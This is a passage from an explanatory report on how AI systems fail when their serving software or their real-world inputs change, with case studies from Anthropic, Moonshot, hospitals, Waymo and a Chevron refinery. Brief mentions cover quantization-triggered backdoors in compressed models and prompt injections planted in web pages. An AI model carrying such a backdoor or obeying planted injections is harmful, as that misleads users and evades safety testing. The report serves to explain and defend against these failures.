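In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's account, which traced the complaints to three separate faults:

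- **Routing:** Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a different context length. In the worst hour, on August 31, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
- **Corrupted output:** A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused errors while the model was generating tokens. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
- **Token selection:** Before picking a token, the server runs a fast, approximate routine to find those with the highest scores. A hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates such routines into instructions for TPUs, affected this step for Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

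Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, adds that one of the faults also affected Opus 3.

Anthropic said that infrastructure bugs alone caused the problems and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The bugs were hard to find because each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and the first complaints looked like ordinary variation. In the Claude Code incident of 2026, by contrast, the serving layer was unaffected.

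Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places and better tools for investigating users' complaints. On Hacker News, Mike Hearn criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. His criticism applies most strongly to the third fault, because a program can compute the highest-scoring tokens exactly and compare them with the approximate routine's list. This is a more direct check than looking for a small drop in answer quality.

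### One model at different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can host the model. Each host chooses the hardware, number format, serving program and *chat template*, the code that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. An error in the template can harm the model's output far more than rounding does.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM. On 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The engineer's server produced 218. There were three causes:

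1. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text and called no tool.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into a data structure, and the template printed that structure into the prompt as if it were text.
3. Some tool calls had identifiers in a slightly wrong format, and vLLM threw those calls away.

After Moonshot repaired the template, the server produced 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325. The remaining errors included calls to tools not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents these errors with software that restricts the tool name in each call to the available tools. Part of the model's apparent reliability on Moonshot's service therefore comes from software that is not included with the published weights.

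Moonshot tests other hosts with the same 4,000 requests. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures how many of a host's tool calls have the right format and how closely the host agrees with Moonshot's service about when to call a tool. The measure of agreement is an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *P* is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and *R* is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made. These are some of the results from November 15, 2025, for the September version of Kimi K2:

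| Host | Tool calls | Right format | Agreement (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | (reference) |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

The temperature was 0.6, so some disagreement is due to chance. When Moonshot ran its own service repeatedly, the agreement score averaged only 84%, so it accepts anything above 80%. Nebius is far below that threshold. The two measures also detect different faults, since all of Groq's calls had the right format but came at different points from Moonshot's. A provider's good result on one model does not guarantee a good result on another. On Kimi K2 Thinking, tested the same day, 86.9% of DeepInfra's calls had the right format.

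In 2026, Moonshot AI released a broader set of tests alongside Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the strange scores people complained about came from users' wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot now enforces the correct ones on its own service. Moonshot still found widespread differences between its service and other hosts. The new tests first check that a host applies the right settings. They then cover images, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers, which can expose cache bugs and quantization damage that don't show up in short answers. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is manageable for a new model but slow for every small software update.

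A difference from the developer's version is not always a fault. *DiFR* (2025) compares five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy and notes that a mismatch could come from heavy quantization or from a harmless difference in the chat template. Hosts can also differ in ways that a test of their answers would miss. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that services offering the same open-weight models varied in speed, maximum context length, supported features and error reporting. An agent that handles one host's error messages correctly may fail on another's.

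### Updated and compromised packages

Serving programs rely on packages, which are code that other people write and update. Many updates have little effect on a model's behavior. In April 2026, a developer who writes as jalemieux ran Google's Gemma 4 26B on 24 tasks before and after an update to llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. The two runs were interchangeable on 19 tasks. On one other task, the model gave a wrong answer before the update and ran out of steps before answering after it. Each task ran only once per version, and some of the prompts and files had also changed, so the test could have missed a small effect. It covered skills such as tool use and memory but did not measure refusals.

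A reasonable security measure in an update can also change a model's behavior. The marker went missing from Kimi K2's prompts because vLLM, for security, passes a template only the options that the template's code names explicitly. Kimi's template accepted the option for the marker without naming it, so vLLM dropped the option and reported no error. Moonshot fixed this by editing a configuration file that people download with the weights. A company that checked only the weights file for changes would have missed both the fault and the fix.

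An attacker who takes over a package could rewrite prompts, replace answers or copy customers' data without touching the weights, because the package's code runs beside the model. Ready-made compressed models carry a similar risk. Kaya cites research in which attackers prepared a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once it is quantized. A safety test of the full-precision model would not reveal the problem.

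## Changes in users, connected systems and the physical world

An AI system can start making more mistakes when the people and conditions it deals with change, even if its weights, prompts, tools and software stay the same. In spring 2020, a sepsis alert went off 43% more often across 24 US hospitals, although the hospitals had a third fewer patients. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left driverless cars waiting at dark traffic lights for answers from overloaded remote staff. The same problem can affect any model with fixed weights, including the chatbots and agents in earlier sections.

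### Dataset shift

*Dataset shift* is a mismatch between the data that developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use, which makes the model perform worse. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) define it this way in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal. Let *x* be an input and *a* the correct answer to it. The probability of meeting a particular pair is:

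$$P(x, a) = P(x)\,P(a \mid x)$$

*P*(*x*) describes how often each kind of input comes up, and *P*(*a* | *x*) describes how inputs relate to correct answers. Either or both can change.

A change in *P*(*x*) alone is a *covariate shift*. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The correct labels are still "cat" and "dog", but the model was not trained on cartoons. The online shop's refund agent faces a covariate shift when customers start sending long messages drafted by their own AI assistants.

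A change in *P*(*a* | *x*) is a *concept shift*. Suppose a parcel's tracking record has shown no movement for ten days. In normal times the parcel is probably lost, so the agent is right to refund the customer. During a postal strike the parcel is probably sitting in a depot, but the agent reads the same record and still pays the refund, which is now usually a mistake.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) also defines *prior probability shift*, in which some answers become more or less common but the cases with a given answer look the same as before. In symbols, *P*(*a*) changes and *P*(*x* | *a*) does not. Authors use these terms differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), for example, uses "concept drift" for any change in *P*(*x*, *a*).

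### Why an alert loses value when a condition becomes rarer

A prior probability shift can make a medical alert nearly useless even if it works as well as before on each kind of patient. An alert's *sensitivity* is the share of sick patients who set it off, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients who do not. Its *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, which also depends on how common the condition is. If a fraction *π* of patients have it, then:

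$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates a sepsis alert across 31,951 hospitalizations. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, occurred in 3.3% of them. The alert had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 14.5% of its warnings were correct.

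Now suppose that sepsis becomes rarer and affects only 0.5% of patients, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For every 10,000 hospitalizations, the formula gives these results (the first PPV differs slightly from the study's because of rounding):

| | Sepsis in 3.3% of patients | Sepsis in 0.5% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 330 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 205 | 31 |
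| False alerts | 1,199 | 1,234 |
| PPV | 14.6% | 2.5% |

The alert's predictive value has fallen by five-sixths, and staff now get about 40 false alarms for each correct alert, up from six. But the number of alerts has fallen by only 10%, so a hospital that just counts them might not notice the problem. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may change too, for example if the remaining cases are milder and harder to recognize.

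### Sepsis alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. They used the same alert threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

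| Time relative to first COVID-19 case | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. The share of patients with an alert generally rose in larger hospitals but varied more in smaller ones.

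That share rose partly because hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the healthiest patients were absent. If none of those patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14%, with the number of alerts unchanged at 953. The further rise to 21% reflects 410 additional alerts a day, which the drop in patients cannot explain.

Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off, call the extra alerts spurious. They argue that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, because many feverish patients now had a virus. That would be a concept shift. But more than a quarter of COVID-19 patients hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so some of the new alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's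 accuracy, so their counts cannot show how many alerts were wrong.

Pausing the alerts could be reasonable in either case. Many hospitals' procedures for responding to a sepsis alert assume a bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment. The model also had weaknesses that the pandemic does not explain. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes a test at a large academic hospital in which the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis.

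### New equipment and outdated thresholds

Many medical models produce a score, and a separate threshold turns that score into a decision. A shift can make the threshold wrong while leaving the model's ranking of patients intact. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a Google model run at 12 screening sites in London, where the model's results did not affect any patient's care.

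The researchers had chosen the thresholds using historical data from around 2016, but the trial began in late 2023. At one screening service, the model would have called back 11.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The model still distinguished cancers from healthy breasts about as well as before, with an AUC (the chance that it scores a random cancer case above a random healthy one) of 0.98 in both the old and new data.

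After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds without changing the weights. The model's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10.0% at the second, while the first human reader's was 4.7% at both. The researchers wanted the model's rate to be within two percentage points of the human reader's, which they achieved only at the first service.

New X-ray machines probably contributed. In the historical data, the model would have recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer. The two groups were different women, so the machine may not account for the whole difference. Kelly and colleagues also point to changes in the patients and to human readers who had become better at avoiding false alarms. A separate study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, supports the role of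 equipment. Its researchers reduced the number of flagged scans by almost a third by setting a different threshold for each of three types of machine.

Good ranking can also hide errors in a forecast. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and applied it unchanged to the next six years. Its AUC, a measure of ranking, averaged 0.875 over those years, slightly above the 0.860 in the training data, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Most of the decline came between 2020 and 2022, when the AUC also fell. Comparing the two bed errors exaggerates the decline because the first was measured on the data used to fit the model. Still, a hospital that looked only at the six-year average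 AUC would have missed the decline.

### When people change their behavior

Patients and staff can cause dataset shift too. Finlayson and colleagues note that after a celebrity's diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may ask to be tested for the same condition. The condition then becomes rarer among those tested, so a positive result is less likely to be correct, as in the sepsis calculation above. They also report that hospitals documented more sepsis when payers reimbursed it differently from other causes of death. For a model trained on those records, the recorded diagnoses could therefore change without any change in the patients' health.

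The model itself causes some of these changes. Finlayson and colleagues describe radiologists who relied too heavily on software for reading mammograms and became worse at detecting cancer. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a simulation using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which a model's influence on care made its later predictions less valid. This can happen when doctors act on a correct warning and prevent the event it predicted. The record then shows alarming signs followed by a good outcome, so the warning looks like a false alarm. Retraining the model on such records may teach it that the signs are harmless.

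### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went out across much of the city, where Alphabet's Waymo runs a fleet of driverless taxis.

Waymo had prepared for traffic lights losing power by having its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they worked well in smaller outages.

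The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that there were no notable problems for the first few hours. At around 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal, the assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

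The city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, gave a different account of the early hours. She testified at a hearing in March 2026 that the city had problems with the cars "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

A modest rise in requests can cause long delays once it exceeds what the assistants can handle. If cars send *λ* requests per minute and the assistants can answer *μ*, the backlog after *t* minutes is roughly:

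$$\text{backlog} = (\lambda - \mu)\,t \qquad \text{when } \lambda > \mu$$

In a hypothetical case, ten remote assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach an assistant. The stopped cars also worsen traffic, which may cause other cars to ask for help. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It declined to tell the city how many it has per car, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), so outsiders cannot repeat this calculation with real figures.

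Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, so SFCTA's description of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis overstates the number of cars. The count also includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, but people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

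Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so they can respond sooner. The company can also now mark a region as blacked out and send this information to its cars. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo product director as saying that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check. Whether the cars are as safe without that check depends on how often remote assistants prevented mistakes.

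These changes address power outages, but other unusual conditions have since stopped Waymo's cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes how dozens of cars were stranded in traffic after a fireworks display and some ran out of power. In November 2026, the company paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links the company's expansion to 15 US cities with a stream of new situations that its cars are not prepared to handle.

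### Chained systems

One system's output is often another system's input, so an update to the first can disturb the second. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors:

| System | What it does | What it receives from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk before surgery | Nothing |
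| B | Suggests doses of anesthetic during surgery | The risk rating from A |
| C | Warns ward staff when a patient's condition worsens | The risk class from A, which sets C's alert threshold |
| D | Helps allocate beds and plan discharges | The probability of deterioration from C |

System A's vendor recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. B and C are unchanged, but both now receive scores distributed differently from those their vendors tested them on, and C may get worse at detecting patients in danger.

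For example, suppose A classes patients as high-risk if their estimated risk is above 10%. C alerts staff when a high-risk patient's heart rate reaches 100 beats per minute, or when a low-risk patient's reaches 120. Before the update, A estimates a 78-year-old man's risk at 12%. Afterwards it estimates 8%, which is closer to the truth, so he moves to the low-risk class. When his heart rate reaches 110 after surgery, C does not alert staff, although it would have done so before the update. C's vendor had tested the 120 threshold on patients whom the old version of A classed as low-risk, and that group contained few people like him. D, which relies on C, may then suggest giving his bed to somebody else.

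Schnurr's example is hypothetical, but *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements of a similar effect in software that a driverless car might use. One model estimated distances from a pair of camera images, and other models used those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the distance model with one that had a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28), then retrained the detectors to work with it. They scored the detectors by average precision, which rewards finding real objects without reporting false ones.

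| Detector | With the original distance model | With the improved one |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, first design | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, second design | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, first design | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, second design | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The improved model was more accurate at short range but less accurate at long range, where most of the cars were. Wu and colleagues had expected pedestrian detection to improve, because they tested it only within 20 meters, where the new distances were better. They suspected that noisier data on distant pedestrians had interfered with the detectors' training. When they left distant pedestrians out of the training data, both designs did better with the improved model than with the original. The losses in car detection were small, but the first pedestrian detector lost almost seven points even after retraining, which systems B and C in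 Schnurr's hospital would not have had.

### Different behavior or a different world

A model can behave differently, or it can behave the same in a world where that behavior is no longer right. Both raise its error rate. If *f*(*x*) is the model's output for input *x*, the error rate is:

$$\text{error rate} = \sum_x P(x)\,P\big(f(x) \neq a \mid x\big)$$

A changed prompt or a fault in the serving stack can alter *f*, the way the whole system responds to a given request. Dataset shift changes *P*(*x*), *P*(*a* | *x*) or both, but does not change *f*. For example, a Waymo car that asked assistants for confirmation at a dark traffic light and waited for their answer followed the same rule at 1 p.m. and at 6 p.m. Waiting was sensible when the assistants answered promptly, but it blocked the street when they were overloaded.

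Anthropic restored Claude Code's earlier behavior by removing the length limit from its instructions, but restoring an earlier version of the sepsis model would not have helped Michigan, because the model had not changed. When outside conditions change, the operator has to adapt the system, as the breast-screening researchers did with their thresholds, or stop using it until conditions return to normal.

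Rerunning an old test may reveal that *f* has changed, but if only the world has changed, the system can still pass perfectly because the test contains the old inputs and correct answers. For example, the refund agent would still pass a test written before the postal strike while refunding customers for parcels that were about to arrive.

When systems are chained together, whether behavior has changed depends on what counts as the system. System C responds exactly as before to the same heart rate and risk class, so its vendor can truthfully report that its behavior has not changed. But the hospital's combined system no longer raises the alert it used to raise for the same patient.

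## How chemical plants handle a change of feedstock

Chemical plants have long had to handle changes in the material that passes through unchanged equipment. US and EU rules require operators to review the safety effects of many changes in advance, a procedure called *management of change*. The Chevron refinery in Richmond, California, followed such a procedure for each new kind of crude oil, but its reviews did not consider the type of corrosion that burst one of its pipes in 2012. This failure resembles several of the AI failures described earlier, but crude oil is much easier to measure than an AI model's inputs, and its effects are easier to predict.

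### The US rule and its exemption

The US rule on management of change is paragraph (l) of 29 CFR 1910.119, a workplace safety regulation for sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The current text is in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. Employers must have written procedures to manage changes "to process chemicals, technology, equipment, and procedures", as well as changes to facilities that affect a covered process. Before making a change, they must address:

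- the technical basis for it
- its impact on safety and health
- any changes it requires in operating procedures
- the time period it needs
- who has to authorize it

They must also inform and train the workers it affects before the changed process starts up.

The rule exempts a *replacement in kind*, which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". If a pump wears out and the plant installs another that meets the same specification, the swap needs no review. The exemption saves plants a lot of paperwork, but it is safe only if the specification covers everything that matters. For example, the refund service that switched from cents to dollars would have counted as a replacement in kind under a specification that covered only the input's format.

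The binding text refers to "process chemicals", which would normally include feedstock, but does not mention feedstock by name. An appendix of non-mandatory guidance explicitly counts modifications to raw materials as changes, and it lists revisions to computer programs among the changes to equipment. Temporary changes count too, and the appendix recommends a time limit for them because they tend to become permanent. A checklist may be enough for a minor change that the plant understands well, while a complex one may need a full hazard evaluation.

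The rule also requires employers to record safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition. These limits are much like the operating envelope of an AI system. According to the appendix, operators may adjust conditions within the limits but need a review to go outside them. A new raw material that keeps the process within every limit can therefore look like normal operation, even though it counts as a change under the same appendix.

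At least every five years, a team has to update the plant's hazard analysis to match the current process, and it may catch changes that these reviews missed. A change that nobody reviewed could still go unexamined for most of that time.

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the rule, reports that its inspectors found refineries failing to manage changes in equipment design, operating procedures, maintenance and facilities, and leaving temporary changes in place too long. OSHA's list does not include changes in raw materials. Refineries may have handled those changes well, or inspectors may have given them less attention.

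### The EU's duty to review when facts change

The EU's law on major chemical accidents is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III. It requires operators of sites in its upper hazard tier to write a safety report, which resembles a safety case. The report must demonstrate that the operator has identified possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit their consequences.

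Article 11 of the European Union directive requires the operator to review the safety report before modifying a process, or "the nature or physical form or quantity of dangerous substances", if the modification could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards. Switching to a more hazardous feedstock could meet this test.

Article 10 also requires the operator to review the report when nothing at the plant has changed. Reviews are due at least every five years, after a major accident, and at any other time when "justified by new facts" or by new technological knowledge about safety. The operator can start such a review, or the authority can request one. The authority examines the updated report and can prohibit the site's continued use. A British regulation, *Review of safety reports*, contains nearly the same duty.

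Under the US rule, a management-of-change review starts when somebody proposes a change. Under Seveso III, a refinery might also have to review its safety report because a similar pipe had burst at another company's plant. A similar duty would suit AI systems, because their operators often learn of a change from its effects. But somebody still has to notice the new fact and decide whether it justifies a review, and Article 10 sets no threshold for that decision.

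### The Richmond refinery fire

On August 6, 2012, a pipe burst in the unit that distills crude oil at Chevron's Richmond refinery. A cloud of vapor engulfed 19 employees and caught fire about two minutes later. All of them escaped, and six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Interim Investigation Report Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013) attributes the pipe rupture to sulfidation corrosion, in which sulfur compounds in hot oil react with the iron in steel. The pipe wall thins slowly over a wide area, so the pipe may burst before anyone sees a small leak. Corrosion speeds up as the oil gets hotter or contains more sulfur.

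In 1984, most of the refinery's crude came from Alaska's North Slope and contained about 1% sulfur. The refinery later bought more foreign crude with a higher sulfur content. By 2012, the share of sulfur in its crude had risen by nearly 85%, including a 32% jump between 1998 and 1999. Even so, the blended oil entering the unit never exceeded the unit's design limit for total sulfur.

Chevron did a management-of-change review for each new crude. The reviews covered general operating issues but not sulfidation corrosion, and none examined how the overall rise in sulfur would affect corrosion in the unit. Chevron had warned in its own corrosion manual that sulfur and temperature can "creep up over time and multiply corrosion rates" before anyone recognizes the problem.

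The section of pipe that burst was 52 inches long and dated from 1976, when its wall was 0.322 inches thick. It lost about 33% of that thickness in its first 26 years and a further 57% near the rupture in the next ten. The average annual losses, as shares of the original thickness, were:

$$\frac{33\%}{26} \approx 1.3\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{57\%}{10} = 5.7\%$$

The wall was therefore thinning about four and a half times as fast in the second period. The acceleration probably began before 2002, since much of the rise in sulfur had happened by then. The ratio is also imprecise because it depends on a single measurement from 2002, taken about a foot from a neighboring elbow. The wall near the later rupture may have had a different thickness.

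### What else changed

The rise in sulfur was one of three changes that could have made the pipe corrode faster:

| Change | Period | Review of its effect on corrosion |
|---|---|---|
| The crude contains more sulfur | 1984–2012 | Reviews of new crudes leave out sulfidation |
| Chevron retires equipment that removed hydrogen sulfide, the most corrosive sulfur compound, from this line | 1991 | No management-of-change review |
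| The oil entering the line gets hotter, from 625 to 680 °F | 1992–2002 | An employee's study in 2002 recommends more inspections |

Changing the raw material, retiring the equipment and running the line hotter all had the same effect, and the changes overlapped, so two measurements of the wall are not enough to work out how much each contributed. The Richmond fire is weaker evidence about feedstock than it first appears, because the plant and its operation changed too.

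The steel's silicon content also mattered. Carbon steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times as fast as carbon steel with more. The pipe that burst contained 0.01% silicon, while the elbow next to it contained 0.16% and had thinned far less. After its own investigation, Chevron blamed sulfur corrosion accelerated by low silicon, according to Richmond Confidential's *Chevron reports cause of August 6 refinery fire* (2013). Low silicon helps explain why this section failed before its neighbors, but the silicon content stayed the same from 1976 to 2012, so it cannot by itself explain why corrosion accelerated.

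The silicon example also shows a weakness in the exemption for replacements in kind. The pipe met an industry standard that set no minimum for silicon. If that standard had been the whole design specification, a plant could have replaced a slow-corroding pipe with a fast-corroding one without a review.

### Why inspections missed the thinning

Engineers estimate how long a pipe will last by dividing the wall it can still afford to lose by the corrosion rate:

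$$\text{remaining life} = \frac{\text{current thickness} - \text{minimum thickness}}{\text{corrosion rate}}$$

In 2002, the refinery's limit for discarding such pipe was a wall thickness of 0.14 inches, or 43.5% of the original. The section that later burst had about 67% left. It would have reached the limit in about 18 years at the earlier thinning rate of 1.3% a year, but in about four years at the later rate of 5.7%. An inspector that year estimated that the line had four years left and recommended replacing it with a more resistant steel.

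Chevron replaced only part of the line at the next major shutdown, in 2007. It never measured the thinned section again, because nobody had added it to the list of points to measure regularly. Most of those points were on elbows and other fittings, which tend to contain more silicon and so corrode more slowly. CSB's *Final Investigation Report Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) explains that data from these fittings suggested the line could run safely through 2016.

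Chevron's corporate corrosion experts recommended in 2009 that refineries measure every component of high-risk lines, but the Richmond refinery did not. In 2011, new measurements showed that the line would fall below its alert thickness of 0.14 inches before the next shutdown in 2016. Chevron lowered the alert thickness to 0.1 inches, based on a strength calculation for one small component, and kept the line in service. By then, the section that later failed was far thinner than the measurements suggested.

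The refinery also left its corrosion monitoring unchanged as sulfur rose. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, had warned that past inspection data are a poor guide for refineries that process tens of different crudes a year. Under its piping code, companies are supposed to put process changes through management of change so that inspectors can adjust their plans. CSB concluded that Chevron had failed to comply with the code by not reviewing the rise in sulfur.

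California's workplace regulator, Cal/OSHA, issued 25 citations to the refinery after the fire, with proposed fines of nearly $1 million. None was for failing to review the rise in sulfur. This shows that a regulator might not enforce a duty to review such changes even after a serious accident, though it does not prove that the omission was legal.

Chevron had a similar failure earlier, in 2002, when a pipe at its Salt Lake City refinery failed from sulfidation after 30 years of regular monitoring that met industry standards. Corrosion was five times as fast at the point of failure as at the monitored points, and both temperature and hydrogen sulfide levels had been rising.

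A wider review also suggests that the substance a refinery processes can contribute to corrosion in its equipment. Wood, Vetere Arellano and Van Wijk (2013), in *Corrosion-Related Accidents in Petroleum Refineries*, examined reports of 99 accidents in EU and OECD countries. Process conditions contributed to the corrosion in 53 of them, and the substance being processed was a factor in 46 of those 53. These figures do not show how often the substance had recently changed, and the sample is too uneven to give accident rates.

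After the fire, Chevron rebuilt the line with steel containing 9% chromium, which resists sulfidation much better. Safety therefore depends less on predicting the effect of each crude, but inspections are still necessary. Earlier in 2012, a pipe made of the same type of steel had failed at a BP refinery in Washington State after hydrogen sulfide collected in a section with no regular flow.

CSB also recommended that Chevron have teams of experts identify every way its equipment could deteriorate and check that safeguards were in place. Chevron completed these reviews at all its US refineries in December 2016, according to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. In such a review, the team is meant to consider sulfidation even if no member already knows about it, which did not happen in Chevron's earlier hazard analyses.

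### Where the comparison with AI holds

Chevron reviewed each new crude at Richmond but checked for the wrong things. AI companies could easily make the same mistake. Some of the compressed models described earlier wrote as well as the originals but refused far fewer harmful requests, so a company that checked only the quality of a compressed model's text would miss the drop in refusals.

Chevron also took most of its measurements where corrosion was slow. A company does something similar if its fixed set of test questions misses the wordings that retrieve an outdated policy. In both cases, more measurements of the same kind would increase confidence without finding the fault.

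Small changes can also add up. A weekly addition to an agent's instructions may look harmless each time, as each new crude did at Richmond. If the company compared each new version only with the previous week's, it would miss a gradual decline, so it also needs to compare each one with the version it originally tested.

### Where it breaks down

A refinery can sample its crude oil, and a few measurements, such as sulfur content and temperature, give a useful but incomplete picture of the risk. No such set of measurements describes everything an AI agent may read. The online shop can record the length and language of its customers' messages, but neither would reveal a false sentence on a web page. Nobody designs crude oil to get past a refinery's inspectors, but attackers do plant prompt injections in web pages.

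A refinery also has more control over when a new input arrives, because it buys the crude and can review it before using it. The shop could review its own policy documents in the same way, but an agent that searches the live web reads new text before anyone at the shop has seen it.

The damage mechanism is better understood in a refinery than in an AI model. Engineers have published curves that predict sulfidation rates from the temperature and the type of steel, which put carbon steel's rate at 125 times that of stainless steel. The predictions are imperfect, as the effect of silicon shows, but engineers know that more sulfur and more heat make corrosion worse. With AI models, developers may not know whether a change will help or harm. A limit like the one on sulfur would be hard to set for a change that helps one model and harms another, as the map-reduce harness did.

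The timing also differs. The Richmond pipe took decades to fail, which gave Chevron many chances to measure it. When the payment company switches from cents to dollars, the next refund can be a hundred times too large. An inspection every five years, or even every week, would come too late to prevent that. Some AI changes are slower, such as the growth of an agent's memory, and some chemical changes are much faster than corrosion, such as those that can occur when materials mix by accident. The US rule requires plants to document the effects of such mixing.

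Changes to an AI system are often easier to undo than a change of feedstock. A refinery that returns to low-sulfur crude still has pipes thinned by corrosion, whereas the length limit that Anthropic removed from Claude Code's instructions had not damaged the model's weights. But undoing a change does not recover money an agent has already paid out.

AI companies can also test changes more easily, because every exact copy of a model has the same weights. The shop can run a thousand old refund requests through a copy of its agent with a new returns policy before any customer is affected. Chevron could not run each new crude through a duplicate refinery for ten years before using it. Measuring one section of a pipeline may also reveal little about another, because their silicon content can differ.

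## What existing rules count as a change to an AI system

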